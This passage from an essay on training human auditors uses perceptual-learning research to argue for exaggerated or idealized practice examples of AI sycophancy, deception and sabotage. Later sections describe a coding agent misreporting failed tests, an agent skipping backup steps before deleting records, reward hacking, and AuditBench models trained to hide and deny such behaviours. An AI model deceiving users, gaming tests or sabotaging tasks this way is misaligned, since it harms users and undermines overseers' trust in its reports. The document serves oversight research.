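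Distinctiveness is less promising for faint cases, because they still resemble many benign ones, whatever the auditor has studied. A memorable exaggerated example will help only if the new case is similar enough to bring it to mind, so the benefit should shrink as the exaggeration grows. That fits the crossover study, in which moderate caricatures helped with true faces and extreme ones did not. The 1998 experiments gave the same result with simple shapes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to exaggerate things other than faces.

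The third explanation is peak shift. When people learn to respond to one thing and not to a similar one, they can respond most strongly to a version that is even less like the one they learned to reject. In one experiment, participants learned to respond to one face and ignore another, then saw images morphed between and around the two. They responded most strongly to images that were less like the ignored face than the face they had learned to respond to. The conclusion was that caricatures benefit from the same shift, away from more typical faces, and are not otherwise special.

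On a hypothetical scale of sycophancy, benign counterparts sit at 0, subtle cases at 3 and exaggerated examples at 10. Auditors who learn to flag the exaggerated examples and pass the benign ones might respond most strongly at 12. A subtle case is far from that peak and close to the benign examples they learned to pass. Peak shift therefore predicts that training on exaggerated examples alone will sharpen the response to blatant cases and do little for subtle ones. It also suggests that training on subtle cases against benign ones would push the peak above 3, so auditors would learn to catch somewhat stronger cases without having studied any.

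Peak shift may be the most relevant of the three for auditor training. The students in the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues studied faces without having to reject any, whereas auditors would learn from misbehaving and benign transcripts side by side. Fading, which makes the training examples less exaggerated step by step, is one attempt to avoid the problem.

### How far the analogy goes

Even the strongest evidence here is about remembering individuals. A student studies a caricature of one person and then recognises that person. The equivalent for an auditor would be to study an exaggerated transcript and then recognise the original, which wouldn't help with auditing. Auditors need to learn a category, such as sycophancy, whose examples can differ in almost every other way. They have to recognise it in new conversations, on other subjects and perhaps with other models.

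The caricature formula works poorly for teaching categories because it exaggerates everything that makes one item unusual. For example, if a sycophantic reply is also very long and full of cooking terms, exaggerating its differences from the average reply would make it more sycophantic and longer, with more cooking terms. An auditor might learn to look for any of the three. To teach the category, a trainer has to exaggerate only what sycophantic replies have in common.

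The other difficulty is that transcripts are hard to average. Any two faces have eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the same arrangement, so a computer can average them point by point. A coding session and a conversation about a divorce have no matching points, and it is hard to say what a transcript halfway between them would be.

The exact choice of average may not matter much. Rhodes and colleagues tried one average made from the three most typical faces and another made from all the faces of the same sex in the experiment, and people identified the drawings equally well with either. But learners probably need some sense of what is normal. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that their students saw many faces from one population and could pick up its norms. They suspect the benefit might shrink or vanish if people saw caricatures in isolation, or among faces with different norms. Auditors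 who practised only on exaggerated examples would be in a similar position.

A benign counterpart can take the place of the average and solve part of both problems:

exaggerated example = benign counterpart + k × (misbehaving transcript − benign counterpart)

Because the two transcripts match in topic, length and tone, exaggerating their differences enlarges mostly the misbehavior. If a user makes five false claims, for example, the benign counterpart corrects all five and the subtle case leaves one uncorrected. With k at 4, the exaggerated example leaves four uncorrected, and the cooking terms don't change. The benign counterpart also stays realistic, whereas caricaturing both transcripts against a common average would distort it too. The arithmetic works only for features that a trainer can count or rate, and the trainer has to choose the right ones.

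Used this way, the formula exaggerates the difference between two categories instead of what is distinctive about an individual. Experiments in which people learn faces one at a time can't establish whether a skill learned on exaggerated differences still works on smaller ones.

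## When learning from exaggerated differences carries over to small ones

Psychologists have tested this more directly by teaching learners an exaggerated difference between two categories and then checking whether they can use the difference at its real size. Lawrence was apparently the first to try this, on animals, in 1952. Psychologists call success "transfer along a continuum" because the learner moves along a scale from where the categories are far apart to where they almost meet. On the whole, exaggeration helps people who don't yet know which feature separates the categories but does little for people who already know.

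### From pigeons to speech sounds

Pashler and Mozer, in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, describe a clear success with pigeons. In 1995, Ploog and Williams taught the birds to peck at one flickering light and ignore another. Both lights flashed for 88 milliseconds at a time, but the light to ignore stayed dark for 88 milliseconds between flashes, while the light to peck stayed dark for 110. Some pigeons had to learn this small difference from the start. For the others, the dark period of the light to peck started at 1,770 milliseconds, and the experimenters gradually shortened it. The second group learned much faster. Other researchers found something similar with octopuses.

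Ploog and Williams also tried a kind of fading that adds an unrelated cue instead of enlarging the real difference. To teach someone two similar Turkish letters this way, a teacher might print one in red and the other in green, then gradually remove the color. Some animal studies had found the method useful, but these pigeons learned more slowly with it than by trial and error. A learner who can answer correctly from the color has little reason to study the shape. Adding praise to a sycophantic reply would likewise add an unrelated cue, whereas leaving more of the user's errors uncorrected would enlarge the real difference.

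The most favorable results with people come from speech. English has two "th" sounds, as in "theta" and "the", which French speakers find hard to tell apart. Jamieson and Morosan trained French speakers on synthetic speech that exaggerated the acoustic difference, and Pashler and Mozer report that this training greatly helped them learn to hear the difference.

Training Japanese adults to distinguish the English "r" and "l" gave a weaker result. McCandliss and colleagues (2002) used a computer model of the vocal tract to produce a range of sounds, including over-articulated ones. Some learners practised on a fixed, difficult pair, while others started with exaggerated sounds that the program adjusted to their performance. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu) cites the study as evidence that easy examples should come first. Pashler and Mozer are more guarded, noting that when learners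 received feedback, adaptive training helped only somewhat more than fixed training, and that three days of fixed training also produced considerable learning. The comparison with feedback matters more here because any sensible course for auditors would tell them whether they were right.

The theory behind that study is also relevant to auditors. According to the theory, a familiar category can keep people from learning a new distinction. A Japanese listener hears both sounds as the same familiar one, and exaggeration makes them different enough to be heard as two. The theory's proponents acknowledged that the success of fixed training was hard to reconcile with it. Still, auditors may have a similar habit, having spent years hearing polite agreement as good service. Breaking such a habit could be harder than learning a distinction from scratch, which is all that Pashler and Mozer's experiments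 required.

### Seven experiments with students

Most of the favorable evidence came from animals and from learners with impairments, so Pashler and Mozer tested ordinary university students. In each of seven experiments, students sorted items into two categories for 480 trials, with feedback after every answer, and then sorted another 160 items without feedback. One group practiced throughout on the small difference used in the final test, while the fading group started with a larger one. In all but one experiment, a computer widened the difference for the fading group after a mistake and narrowed it after three correct answers in a row, though never below its size in the test. Guessing or favoring one answer would score about 50%.

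In the first experiment, the students judged whether a tone was longer or shorter than half a second. They knew from the start that only its length mattered. The test tones lasted 530 and 470 milliseconds, and the fading group began with tones of 600 and 400. That group scored 67.8% on the final test and the other group scored 66.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used lines of 104 and 96 pixels. The fading group did about 3 points worse, which was also within the range of chance.

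The adaptive program might have been the problem, because it left the average student practising on differences larger than those in the test. The third experiment therefore shrank the difference between the lines on a fixed schedule, from 52 pixels to 8, and everyone finished practising at the test's level. Students scored 75.8% with fading and 74.9% without. The experiments were small, and the second and third could have missed a true effect of several percentage points in either direction, but they do rule out a large benefit.

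The fourth experiment had a different result. Students sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World" types, which differed only in horn height, by the same 8 pixels that separated the lines in the earlier tests. Eye size, head lightness and the presence of a nose varied at random, and nobody told the students which feature mattered. Those who practised at the test's level learned nothing and scored 49.0%, while the fading group scored 69.0%.

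Outperforming a group that learned nothing is easy, so Pashler and Mozer raised the real difference to 20 pixels in the fifth experiment. This time, the students who practised only at the real size learned something and scored 67.1%, while the fading group scored 97.8%.

The sixth experiment returned to 8 pixels, but halfway through practice a one-sentence message told both groups that the horns were what mattered. The students who had practised at the test's level had been guessing until then, and their scores rose immediately. They finished at 75.1%, against 69.5% for the fading group, a gap that could be chance. The message also helped the fading group, which suggests that exaggeration had not made the feature fully clear to everyone. The score of 75.1% is close to what students managed with plain lines that differed by the same amount, so the message seems to have brought people roughly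 to the limit of what they could see.

In the seventh experiment, the types differed in a feature that is harder to name, color saturation (how vivid a color is), while hue and brightness varied at random. Students knew only that something about the color mattered. The fading group scored 60.9% and the other group 51.0%, but the fading group's accuracy dropped during the test, from 68.2% in the first block of 40 trials to 57.1% in the last. Pashler and Mozer link the decline to the end of feedback. Like students in the test, auditors at work get little feedback, since they seldom find out whether a flag was correct.

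| Feature that separated the categories | Did students know it? | Effect of fading on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone | Yes | +2 points |
| Length of a line | Yes | −3 points |
| Length of a line, fixed schedule | Yes | +1 point |
| Horn height, 8 pixels apart | No | +20 points |
| Horn height, 20 pixels apart | No | +31 points |
| Horn height, 8 pixels apart | From halfway | −6 points |
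| Color saturation | Only that color mattered | +10 points |

Only the gains of 20, 31 and 10 points are too large to put down to chance. In a follow-up to the color experiment, which complicates the pattern slightly, Pashler and Mozer held hue and brightness constant for each student, so only saturation varied. Students who practised at the test's level still learned almost nothing, and fading still helped, though apparently somewhat less. People can apparently miss a feature they have no ready word for even when nothing distracts them from it.

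### Why easy examples might be wasted

The demon results are surprising from the standpoint of machine learning, where examples near the boundary between two categories are usually the most informative. Suppose an auditor knows to judge a reply by the share of a user's errors it leaves uncorrected, but not how large a share is acceptable. Learning that 45% is acceptable and 55% is too much places the limit between those two figures, while learning only that 95% is too much leaves almost the whole range possible.

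In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) compares three ways of finding such a threshold. For a learner who sees random examples, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. A learner who can choose which examples to ask about halves the error with each one. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just to each side of it. Support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, also set their boundary by the cases closest to it.

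Many psychological theories hold that people revise their idea of a category mainly when they make a mistake, and fading is designed to prevent mistakes. If those theories fully explained how people learn categories, the students who practised on hard demons should have learned more.

The argument works only if the learner already knows which scale the threshold is on. The students sorting demons had to find the right scale first. The students judging tones and lines already knew it, but even they got no measurable benefit from practising only on hard cases, so the information near the boundary may matter less to people than to a classifier.

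### What far and near examples each teach

Khan and colleagues analysed this two-part problem mathematically. Their imaginary learner attends to one feature at a time and never forgets an example. It learns as follows:

1. The learner considers every rule that puts a cut-off somewhere on one feature, such as "a reply is sycophantic if its warmth is above 60."
2. Each labelled example eliminates the rules that contradict it.
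3. The learner picks one of the surviving rules at random and uses it until an example contradicts it, then picks another.

Suppose replies vary in warmth and in the percentage of the user's errors they leave uncorrected, both on a scale from 0 to 100. A reply is sycophantic if it leaves more than 50% of the errors uncorrected, regardless of its warmth. The learner sees a sycophantic reply with a warmth of 70 and a benign one with a warmth of 40. Any warmth cut-off between 40 and 70 would separate them, so the learner can't rule out a 30-point range of wrong rules.

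The teacher's choice of examples determines how many correct-feature rules remain. If the sycophantic reply leaves 55% of errors uncorrected and the benign one leaves 45%, only the cut-offs between 45% and 55% remain, a range of 10 points. A rule chosen at random from those remaining then has a 10 in 40 chance of being about corrections. If the replies instead leave 95% and 5% of errors uncorrected, the chance is 90 in 120.

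| First pair of examples | Surviving range, corrections | Surviving range, warmth | Chance of using the right feature | Expected error on new replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% uncorrected | 10 points | 30 points | 25% | 38% |
| 95% and 5% uncorrected | 90 points | 30 points | 75% | 29% |

A learner who judges replies by warmth will be wrong half the time, because warmth is unrelated to sycophancy here, while one who judges by corrections will be wrong only on replies between their cut-off and the true one. The extreme pair tells the learner much less about where the cut-off is, but makes them far more likely to look at corrections.

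Now the teacher shows a cool reply, with a warmth of 30, that leaves every error uncorrected. The benign reply's warmth falls between those of sycophantic replies, so no cut-off on warmth can separate them. Only rules about corrections still fit the examples, and distant examples are of little use from here on. The learner who started with the extreme pair could still place the cut-off for corrections anywhere from 5 to 95, with an average error of 22.5%. Showing the closer pair next would reduce that error to 2.5%.

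The general result puts each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true cut-off at ½. The teacher shows one example from the category, at position a on the relevant feature, and one from outside it, at position b. If c is the total range of wrong-feature rules that survive, the expected error is:

R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

The error is smallest when b = 1 − a and

a = [√(c² + 2c) − c + 1] / 2

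If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is ½, so teaching should start at the boundary. Each irrelevant feature adds an average of ⅓ to c. With ten features in all, c averages 3 and the best starting position is 0.94. With a hundred features, the best starting position is 0.99, which is nearly the end of the scale.

In the warmth example, c is 0.3. The best first pair would leave about 77% and 23% of errors uncorrected, for an expected error of 27%, so the more extreme pair is slightly too exaggerated. Moderate exaggeration is enough when there are few distractions.

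Additional examples quickly eliminate irrelevant rules, because random warmth values are unlikely to keep matching the labels. For ten features, the formulas give a very fast fading schedule, with the best positions for the first five sycophantic examples at about 0.94, 0.82, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, each paired with a benign example on the other side.

Khan and colleagues developed the theory after watching 31 people teach a robot which everyday objects it could pick up with one hand. Twenty started with the object they considered easiest to grasp and six with the hardest, while nobody started near their own boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. The robot was not really learning, so the experiment shows how people like to teach, not whether their teaching works. When 32 people taught a distinction between lines instead, 56% started at the boundary. That fits the theory if people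 think of lines as having fewer irrelevant features than everyday objects.

### Why people need the exaggeration

The theory explains why distant examples help early on, but not why the students who practised on hard demons stayed at chance. Khan and colleagues calculate the best way to reduce error after each new example. A learner who never forgets is left with the same rules whatever order the examples come in, and hard examples rule out more rules. With ten features, such a learner would have ruled out nearly all the rules based on the wrong feature after ten examples, whereas the students saw 480.

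Pashler and Mozer's preferred explanation fills this gap by assuming that students track only roughly how well each feature goes with each category, misjudging some demons and misremembering others. Someone who is barely looking at the horns might misjudge their height by 20 pixels. A real difference of 8 pixels would be lost among such errors, but one of 40 would stand out. Stretching a feature doesn't change its correlation with the category, so a student who measured and remembered everything perfectly would find the feature just as quickly without exaggeration.

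People may also look first at whatever varies most. Pashler and Mozer point out that this could be tested by making an irrelevant feature vary more, which should interfere with learning if the explanation is right. Either way, trainers have reason to be careful, because if practice replies range from cold to effusive in tone while the number of missing corrections barely changes, tone will be the obvious thing for trainees to study.

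Benign counterparts help with this problem. If a sycophantic reply and its benign counterpart are equally warm, the learner can rule out every warmth cut-off from that one pair, because none of them separates the two replies. If a trainer could match every irrelevant feature perfectly, c would be zero and the learner could start with subtle cases. In practice, trainers can match only the features they think of, and auditors may not compare the two transcripts closely enough to benefit. Even so, closer matching should reduce the amount of exaggeration a course needs.

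### Clear examples that nobody has exaggerated

Trainers can only exaggerate a feature if they know what it is. Pashler and Mozer doubt that anyone could exaggerate features reliably in fields such as dermatology, where even experts struggle to describe the features they use. They suggest having a panel of people with some skill classify natural examples, then using the examples the panel finds easiest early in training. Someone training auditors could select real transcripts in the same way.

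The psychologist Bradley Love and his colleagues have tested a more thorough version of this idea, in which learners see only clear examples. Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, start from the view that people judge an uncertain case by recalling a few similar ones. Which ones they recall depends partly on chance, however much experience they have.

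Suppose that 70% of the transcripts in which an agent deletes a certain kind of file are sabotage, and the rest are innocent. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, an auditor with no other evidence should call every such case sabotage, and would be right 70% of the time. An auditor who instead recalls three past cases at random and goes with the majority will call it sabotage 78% of the time and be right only 61% of the time. Seeing more cases in training doesn't help, because about 30% of the remembered cases will still be innocent. But if the trainers had labelled every such case sabotage, the auditor would always recall three sabotage cases, and would be right 70% of the time.

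Giguère and Love explain, in terms of signal detection, that recalling only a few cases makes the criterion shift from one decision to the next (quoted in Bownds, 2013, *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes*). An auditor might flag a transcript in the morning and pass a nearly identical one in the afternoon because different precedents came to mind. This inconsistency lowers measured sensitivity even if the auditor reads both transcripts equally well.

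Three experiments support the idea. In each, people trained on idealized examples did better on realistic ones than people trained on realistic examples. *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (Giguère and Love, 2011) describes two that used perceptual categories and idealized either the spread of the examples or the feedback. *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes the third, which used real baseball games. Participants guessed the winner of each game and then heard the result. One group heard the true results, while the other heard invented ones in which the team with the better record always won. Both groups then predicted the rest of the season's games without feedback. The group trained on invented results did significantly better and came close to the performance of a computer model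 optimized for the task.

Computer classifiers that weigh every past example should not benefit from such cleaning. When Giguère and Love altered theirs to recall only a few examples at random, the results matched the human pattern. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) calculated which training sets would work best for learners with limited recall, and found that these tended not to be representative samples.

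Of these experiments, the one closest to auditing used mammograms. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, first had people judge a set of images to find out which were relatively unambiguous. One group of participants then trained only on those, and another trained on a representative range of images. When both groups classified images of varied difficulty as normal or tumorous, the first group was more accurate, but it had trouble with images very unlike any it had trained on.

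That limit matters for auditors because real transcripts vary widely. Someone who has practised only on chat conversations may do badly with a long coding session, however clear the practice examples were. A very subtle case may also count as "dissimilar" if every practice example was blatant. Clear examples therefore need to cover the range of settings auditors will encounter in their work.

None of this research shows that exaggeration works, because it tested idealized examples, which clearly belong to their category but need not be exaggerated. The mammograms were ordinary images that people found easy to classify. The baseball experiment changed the results of games without making the better teams any stronger. Idealizing a category can even make it less extreme, because narrowing its spread removes the most unusual members along with the ambiguous ones, and those unusual members may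 be the most exaggerated.

An ideal example of sycophancy need not be exaggerated. It could be a reply that politely accepts one plainly false claim and is no more intense than usual. Exaggeration also doesn't guarantee clarity, since a grovelling reply to a question with no right answer could still be ambiguous. Trainers could therefore use natural transcripts on which experts agree, as a cheaper alternative to exaggerated ones. That should suit sycophancy well, because individual experts rate its subtler forms so differently, and training on disputed cases would give auditors conflicting precedents to remember.

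### Which auditors should benefit

Exaggerated examples should help most when the misbehavior is visible in the transcript but auditors, like the students sorting demons, don't know which of the transcript's many features to look at. Transcripts have far more irrelevant features than cartoon demons do, including length, subject, formatting and the writer's mood. Under Khan and colleagues' theory, this is a reason to start with a large difference.

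How much auditors can gain depends on how large the real difference is. With demons, students trained with fading reached 98% when the horns differed by 20 pixels but only 69% when they differed by 8. Learning which feature matters doesn't make a faint difference clearer, so an auditor who knows exactly what to look for may still struggle to judge a sycophantic reply that leaves out one minor qualification.

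Practice time is a concern, because a transcript takes much longer to read than a demon takes to look at. At three minutes each, 480 transcripts would take 24 hours. The fading group in the fourth experiment averaged 86% from the third block of practice onwards, after about 80 demons. Eighty transcripts would take four hours, which is a realistic length for a course. We don't know whether people learn from transcripts at the same rate, and practice on differences close to their real size would take extra time.

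The features that are hardest to name are promising targets for this training, but the gains may not last. A model's reasoning can favour a convenient interpretation at every step without any one sentence being clearly wrong. Auditors could learn to recognise this bias from examples in which it is strong, as the students did with color saturation. Those students lost much of their advantage within 160 trials after feedback ended, so a single course is unlikely to be enough for months of unsupervised auditing.

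If the distinguishing feature can be described in a sentence, describing it should work about as well as showing exaggerated examples. Telling auditors to "check whether the reply leaves any of the user's false claims uncorrected" is like telling learners to look at the horns, and the instruction takes a few seconds to read. Many of the misses in the baseline test that looked like good targets for exaggerated examples may be fixable this way, because the auditors recognised the problem as soon as someone pointed to the passage.

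Naming the feature to look for gives less complete guidance for transcripts than for demons, whose horns are always in the same place. An auditor told to look for "selective evidence" must still work out which evidence is missing and where it should have appeared. So trainers should first try including the one-sentence description in the written briefing, before the baseline test. If the briefed auditors do as well as the specialists who received the same description, they have little left to learn from exaggerated examples of that misbehavior.

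## Making graded examples of sycophancy, deception and sabotage

Once a trainer has found a misbehavior that auditors still miss after a briefing, the trainer has to choose which feature of it to exaggerate. Flattery is probably the wrong choice for sycophancy, though it is the obvious one.

### Flattery and agreement are separate

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish two behaviors that people often lump together. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, and found a different pattern for each behavior. They then strengthened one pattern at a time.

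In Qwen3-30B, strengthening sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Praise and agreement with true claims changed much less, with the larger of the two changes averaging 1.0 point. The separation was weaker in a smaller Llama model, where strengthening praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the more affected of the other two behaviors by 7.9. Most of the tests used sums, simple facts and stock compliments, and real conversations will be messier. Even so, a trainer can produce sycophantic agreement without much praise, or praise without much sycophantic agreement.

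Readers seem to need less help with flattery than with uncritical agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a questionnaire study, had people read a conversation and rate the chatbot in it. In the two main samples, of 291 and 295 people, those who found the chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but ratings of its uncritical agreement were almost unrelated to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). This fits Sun and Wang's finding that changing sides made a chatbot seem less authentic only when it also paid compliments.

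Auditors who practise on gushing examples may get better at spotting obvious flattery, which they can already do, and may even come to treat a sober tone as a sign of honesty. To teach them to notice quiet agreement, a trainer should widen the gap between what the reply tells the user and what an honest adviser would say, while keeping the reply's warmth the same.

### One reply at four strengths

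Measuring that gap requires a definition of sycophancy that doesn't depend on tone. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which a conversation must meet:

1. The user gives a cue by expressing a belief, preference or view of themselves.
2. The reply moves towards that cue, for example by agreeing, by building on the assumption or by leaving out a correction.
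3. The move costs honesty or independent judgement. A knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

To use the test, a trainer might start with a message from a shop owner, who writes in late December that sales rose 12% in the two weeks after a new window display went up. The owner concludes that the display works and wants to buy one for each of the company's other eight branches. Every version of the reply begins by congratulating the owner on a good fortnight and ends by offering to help with the next step. Only the two middle sentences change, and they always total 25 words.

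| Version | The sentences that change | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Benign counterpart | "Sales usually climb before Christmas anyway, so this rise doesn't show that the display worked. Check the branches without one before you buy any more." | Challenges the conclusion |
| Strength 1 | "Sales usually climb before Christmas anyway, so the season may have helped the display a little. Start with the busiest branches when you buy more." | Mentions the problem but plays it down |
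| Strength 2 | "A window display is often the first thing that passers-by notice about a shop in winter. Start with the busiest branches when you buy more." | Leaves the problem out |
| Strength 3 | "A rise of 12% in two weeks shows that the new display is bringing customers in. Start with the busiest branches when you buy more." | Endorses the conclusion |
| Strength 4 | "A 12% rise is too big to be seasonal, so the display must be the cause. Order all eight now, and don't bother comparing branches." | Invents support and advises against checking |

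The cue is the same at every strength. From strength 1 to strength 4, the reply moves closer to the owner's belief and further from the advice to check first. Even strength 4 contains no gushing, so an auditor can't catch it by its tone.

The strength numbers measure how far each reply departs from honest advice, which may not match how hard it is to catch. At strength 1, the word "Christmas" suggests the other explanation to the auditor, while at strength 2 the auditor has to think of it unprompted. Auditors may therefore miss strength 2 most often, but only a test with auditors can show whether they do.

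Li and colleagues also grade sycophancy by severity, but their three levels combine how dishonest the response is with how high the real-world stakes are. A training series should keep the stakes fixed.

A course needs examples on more than one topic, because auditors could otherwise just learn to distrust the words "busiest branches". It also needs other forms of sycophancy. Li and colleagues list giving way under pressure, where a model abandons a sound answer because the user objects. Graded examples of this could range from conceding a detail to withdrawing the whole answer. In the benign counterpart, the model would change its answer just as fully, but because the user had supplied new evidence.

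### When praise is the target

Unwarranted praise is also sycophantic, and auditors who need to catch it should have a separate set of examples. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define it as the excess over what the situation warrants:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

A user deserves more praise the better their work is than one would expect from them. A five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same, so a trainer can make the praise more excessive by changing the user and keeping the reply the same. Suppose the reply contains 0.6 units of praise, and the situation warrants 0.5 for the child and 0.1 for the engineer. The excess is then 0.1 for the child and 0.5 for the engineer, but an auditor who only counts compliments can't tell the two transcripts apart.

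The study also suggests that natural examples are easier to find in conversations about moral reasoning, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its replies, than in those about economics, where it did so in only 1.3%. A set of examples made up mostly of sums and exam questions would be unlike the conversations in which auditors will encounter the problem.

### What to enlarge in deception and sabotage

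Philosophers typically define a lie as an explicit assertion that the speaker believes to be false, as Marsili explains in *Lying and Insincerity*. A trainer can't observe what a model believes, but can observe what it has reason to believe from the files it has opened, the results its tools have returned or the answer it gives when asked neutrally. Every example of deception therefore needs two passages, one with the evidence and one with the statement that contradicts it. The benign counterpart has the same evidence and an accurate statement. In a second useful benign case, a model that never received the evidence makes a false statement by mistake.

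Take a coding agent that runs 20 tests and reports the results to its user. The trainer could make the deception stronger in any of these ways:

- **More instances.** The agent misreports six results instead of one.
- **Larger consequences.** The failed test protects a payment system instead of a spelling checker.
- **Plainer evidence.** The failed result appears directly above the report instead of several pages earlier.

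More instances and plainer evidence make the contradiction easier to find. Larger consequences may persuade an auditor to read more carefully, but they don't make the contradiction itself easier to find. They could also make auditors think that deception about small matters doesn't count, so the consequences should stay roughly constant within a series.

Sabotage can consist of skipping one step. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records and gives it a checklist: back up the records, test that the backup can be restored, copy everything across, confirm that the new copy is complete, and delete the original. In the subtle example, the agent skips only the backup test, then deletes the original. In an exaggerated example, it also skips the backup itself and the check that the new copy is complete. In one benign counterpart, the agent completes every step, and in another,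 it can't test the backup, so it tells the company and waits before deleting anything.

A single omission rarely shows intent, since a careless agent could produce the same transcript. As in the baseline test, auditors should get full credit for finding the omission, whether or not they guess the motive.

### Do blatant and subtle cases differ in kind?

A serious objection to grading examples like this is that blatant and subtle cases may not lie on the same scale. A caricature exaggerates a nose by making it longer, but an agent either tested the backup or didn't, and six false reports are six lies rather than a more intense version of one. The students who learned to sort cartoon demons went from large differences in horn height to small ones, whereas an auditor who goes from spotting a wrecked database to spotting one missing step may be moving to a different task.

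In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) argues that lying allows intermediate cases, most obviously when the speaker is uncertain. Most philosophers had assumed that a speaker believes a statement to be either true or false. On Marsili's view, the coding agent's claim that "the fix works" is further from the evidence when 19 of 20 tests have failed than when two have. This gives some deception a real scale, but it doesn't help with grading an omitted step.

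Graded examples can vary how visible the wrongdoing is, even when the wrongdoing itself doesn't come in degrees. The agent either tested the backup or didn't, but the transcript can make a failure to test it obvious or subtle. Practice on the obvious version prepares an auditor for the subtle one only if the auditor has to do the same thing in both. A trainer can check this by asking specialists which passages an auditor must compare at each level of visibility. In the customer records example, the auditor always compares the checklist with the list of commands the agent ran, whether one step is missing or three.

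This test also rules out examples in which the agent confesses, such as a sabotage transcript where it writes in its notes that it wants the records to be unrecoverable. An auditor could catch that by reading one sentence, without looking at the checklist, so it would not prepare them for the case with a single missing step. Transcripts with confessions may be worth teaching separately.

The shop series passes less clearly. At every strength, the auditor has to compare what the reply implies about the display with what the date implies about sales. But at strengths 3 and 4 the reply also contains a false or unsupported sentence the auditor can object to, while at strengths 1 and 2 it has only a wrong emphasis or a gap. If auditors improve at strengths 3 and 4 but not at 1 and 2, the critic will have been right about this series.

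### Four ways to produce the examples

Trainers can write examples by hand, prompt a model to produce them, fine-tune a model organism (a model deliberately given a known misbehavior), or alter a model's activations while it writes.

| Method | Cost | Control over strength | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Hours of skilled work per series | Close, sentence by sentence | The writer's habits show through |
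| Prompting a model | Low per transcript, plus sorting | Rough | Flattery and enthusiasm rise along with agreement |
| Fine-tuning a model organism | Thousands of training texts per behavior, unless someone has released a suitable model | Rough, and varies between transcripts | Other quirks from the original model or the training data |
| Altering activations | Needs the model's weights, then cheap | A numerical dial with a narrow range | Incoherent text and changes in unrelated traits |

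Writing by hand is the only method that reliably changes just one thing, but it is slow. At 20 minutes a version, 30 series of five versions each would take 50 hours. Long agent transcripts would take longer to write from scratch, so it makes more sense to start with a real, benign transcript, remove a step and correct any later passages that depend on it.

Prompting is much faster but less precise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* instructed chatbots either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In the first of the two main samples, the two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement, 1.85 in obsequiousness and 0.46 in excitement. These instructions produced clearly different chatbots but isolated agreement poorly, since obsequiousness changed almost as much. Asking the model to avoid compliments might help.

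Incidental details of a prompt can also greatly change the strength of the misbehavior. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario to test another and further models score the result from 1 to 10. The study measured reward hacking, defined as using unintended workarounds to finish impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of models, giving the scenario-writing model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it transcripts from a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a summary of the benchmark without transcripts produced most of that increase. Neither addition had a consistent effect on sycophancy scores, which varied widely.

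A trainer should therefore grade the transcripts, not the instructions that produced them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, did something similar to create training data for a model. They used different instructions to draw out varying degrees of a misbehavior and sampled several replies to each question. They scored each reply by how many of about 50 specified bad habits it displayed, counting only those that could apply, and paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. For auditor training, the score could be the number of user errors a reply leaves uncorrected.

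### What AuditBench offers

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to compare auditing tools, contains 56 model organisms that anyone can download. Each of its 14 behaviors appears in four models that were trained differently. Two learned the behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. All four were then trained not to admit the behavior. One model in each pair was trained only to imitate good replies, while the other was also penalized for confessing.

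The behaviors range from obvious to obscure. Flattery and self-promotion appear in many replies, while giving only positive feedback appears only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. Flattery and deferring to users who are wrong are separate behaviors in this set, so a trainer can use examples of the second alone. For deception and sabotage, some models invent citations, present code rigged to pass its tests as a complete solution, or build exploitable flaws into the reward functions used to train other systems.

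To measure how strongly each model showed its trained behavior, the researchers put it through 50 scenarios designed to bring that behavior out, and an AI classifier scored the results on a ten-point scale. Every model had a higher average score than the same model without the training, but any single transcript may contain a strong example of the behavior, a weak one or none.

The AI investigator's success in identifying a model's behavior depended heavily on which of the four kinds of training the model had received. Across all the tools it tried, the investigator identified 51.3% of the behaviors in the easiest group (learned from documents, no penalty for confessing) and 22.2% in the hardest (learned from conversations, with the penalty). It would be a mistake to use these figures to grade transcripts, because training a model not to confess makes it harder to question but doesn't necessarily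 make its misbehavior less obvious in a transcript.

With ordinary prompting, the investigator reliably identified flattery but identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. This is further evidence that quiet agreement is harder to catch than flattery, although the investigator had to provoke the behavior first, and an auditor reading a finished transcript does not.

Transcripts from these models still need sorting. AuditBench defines its flattery as "sensible and appropriate", so some of the praise may be deserved. The researchers also left the original model's quirks in place, so a transcript can contain problems they didn't introduce.

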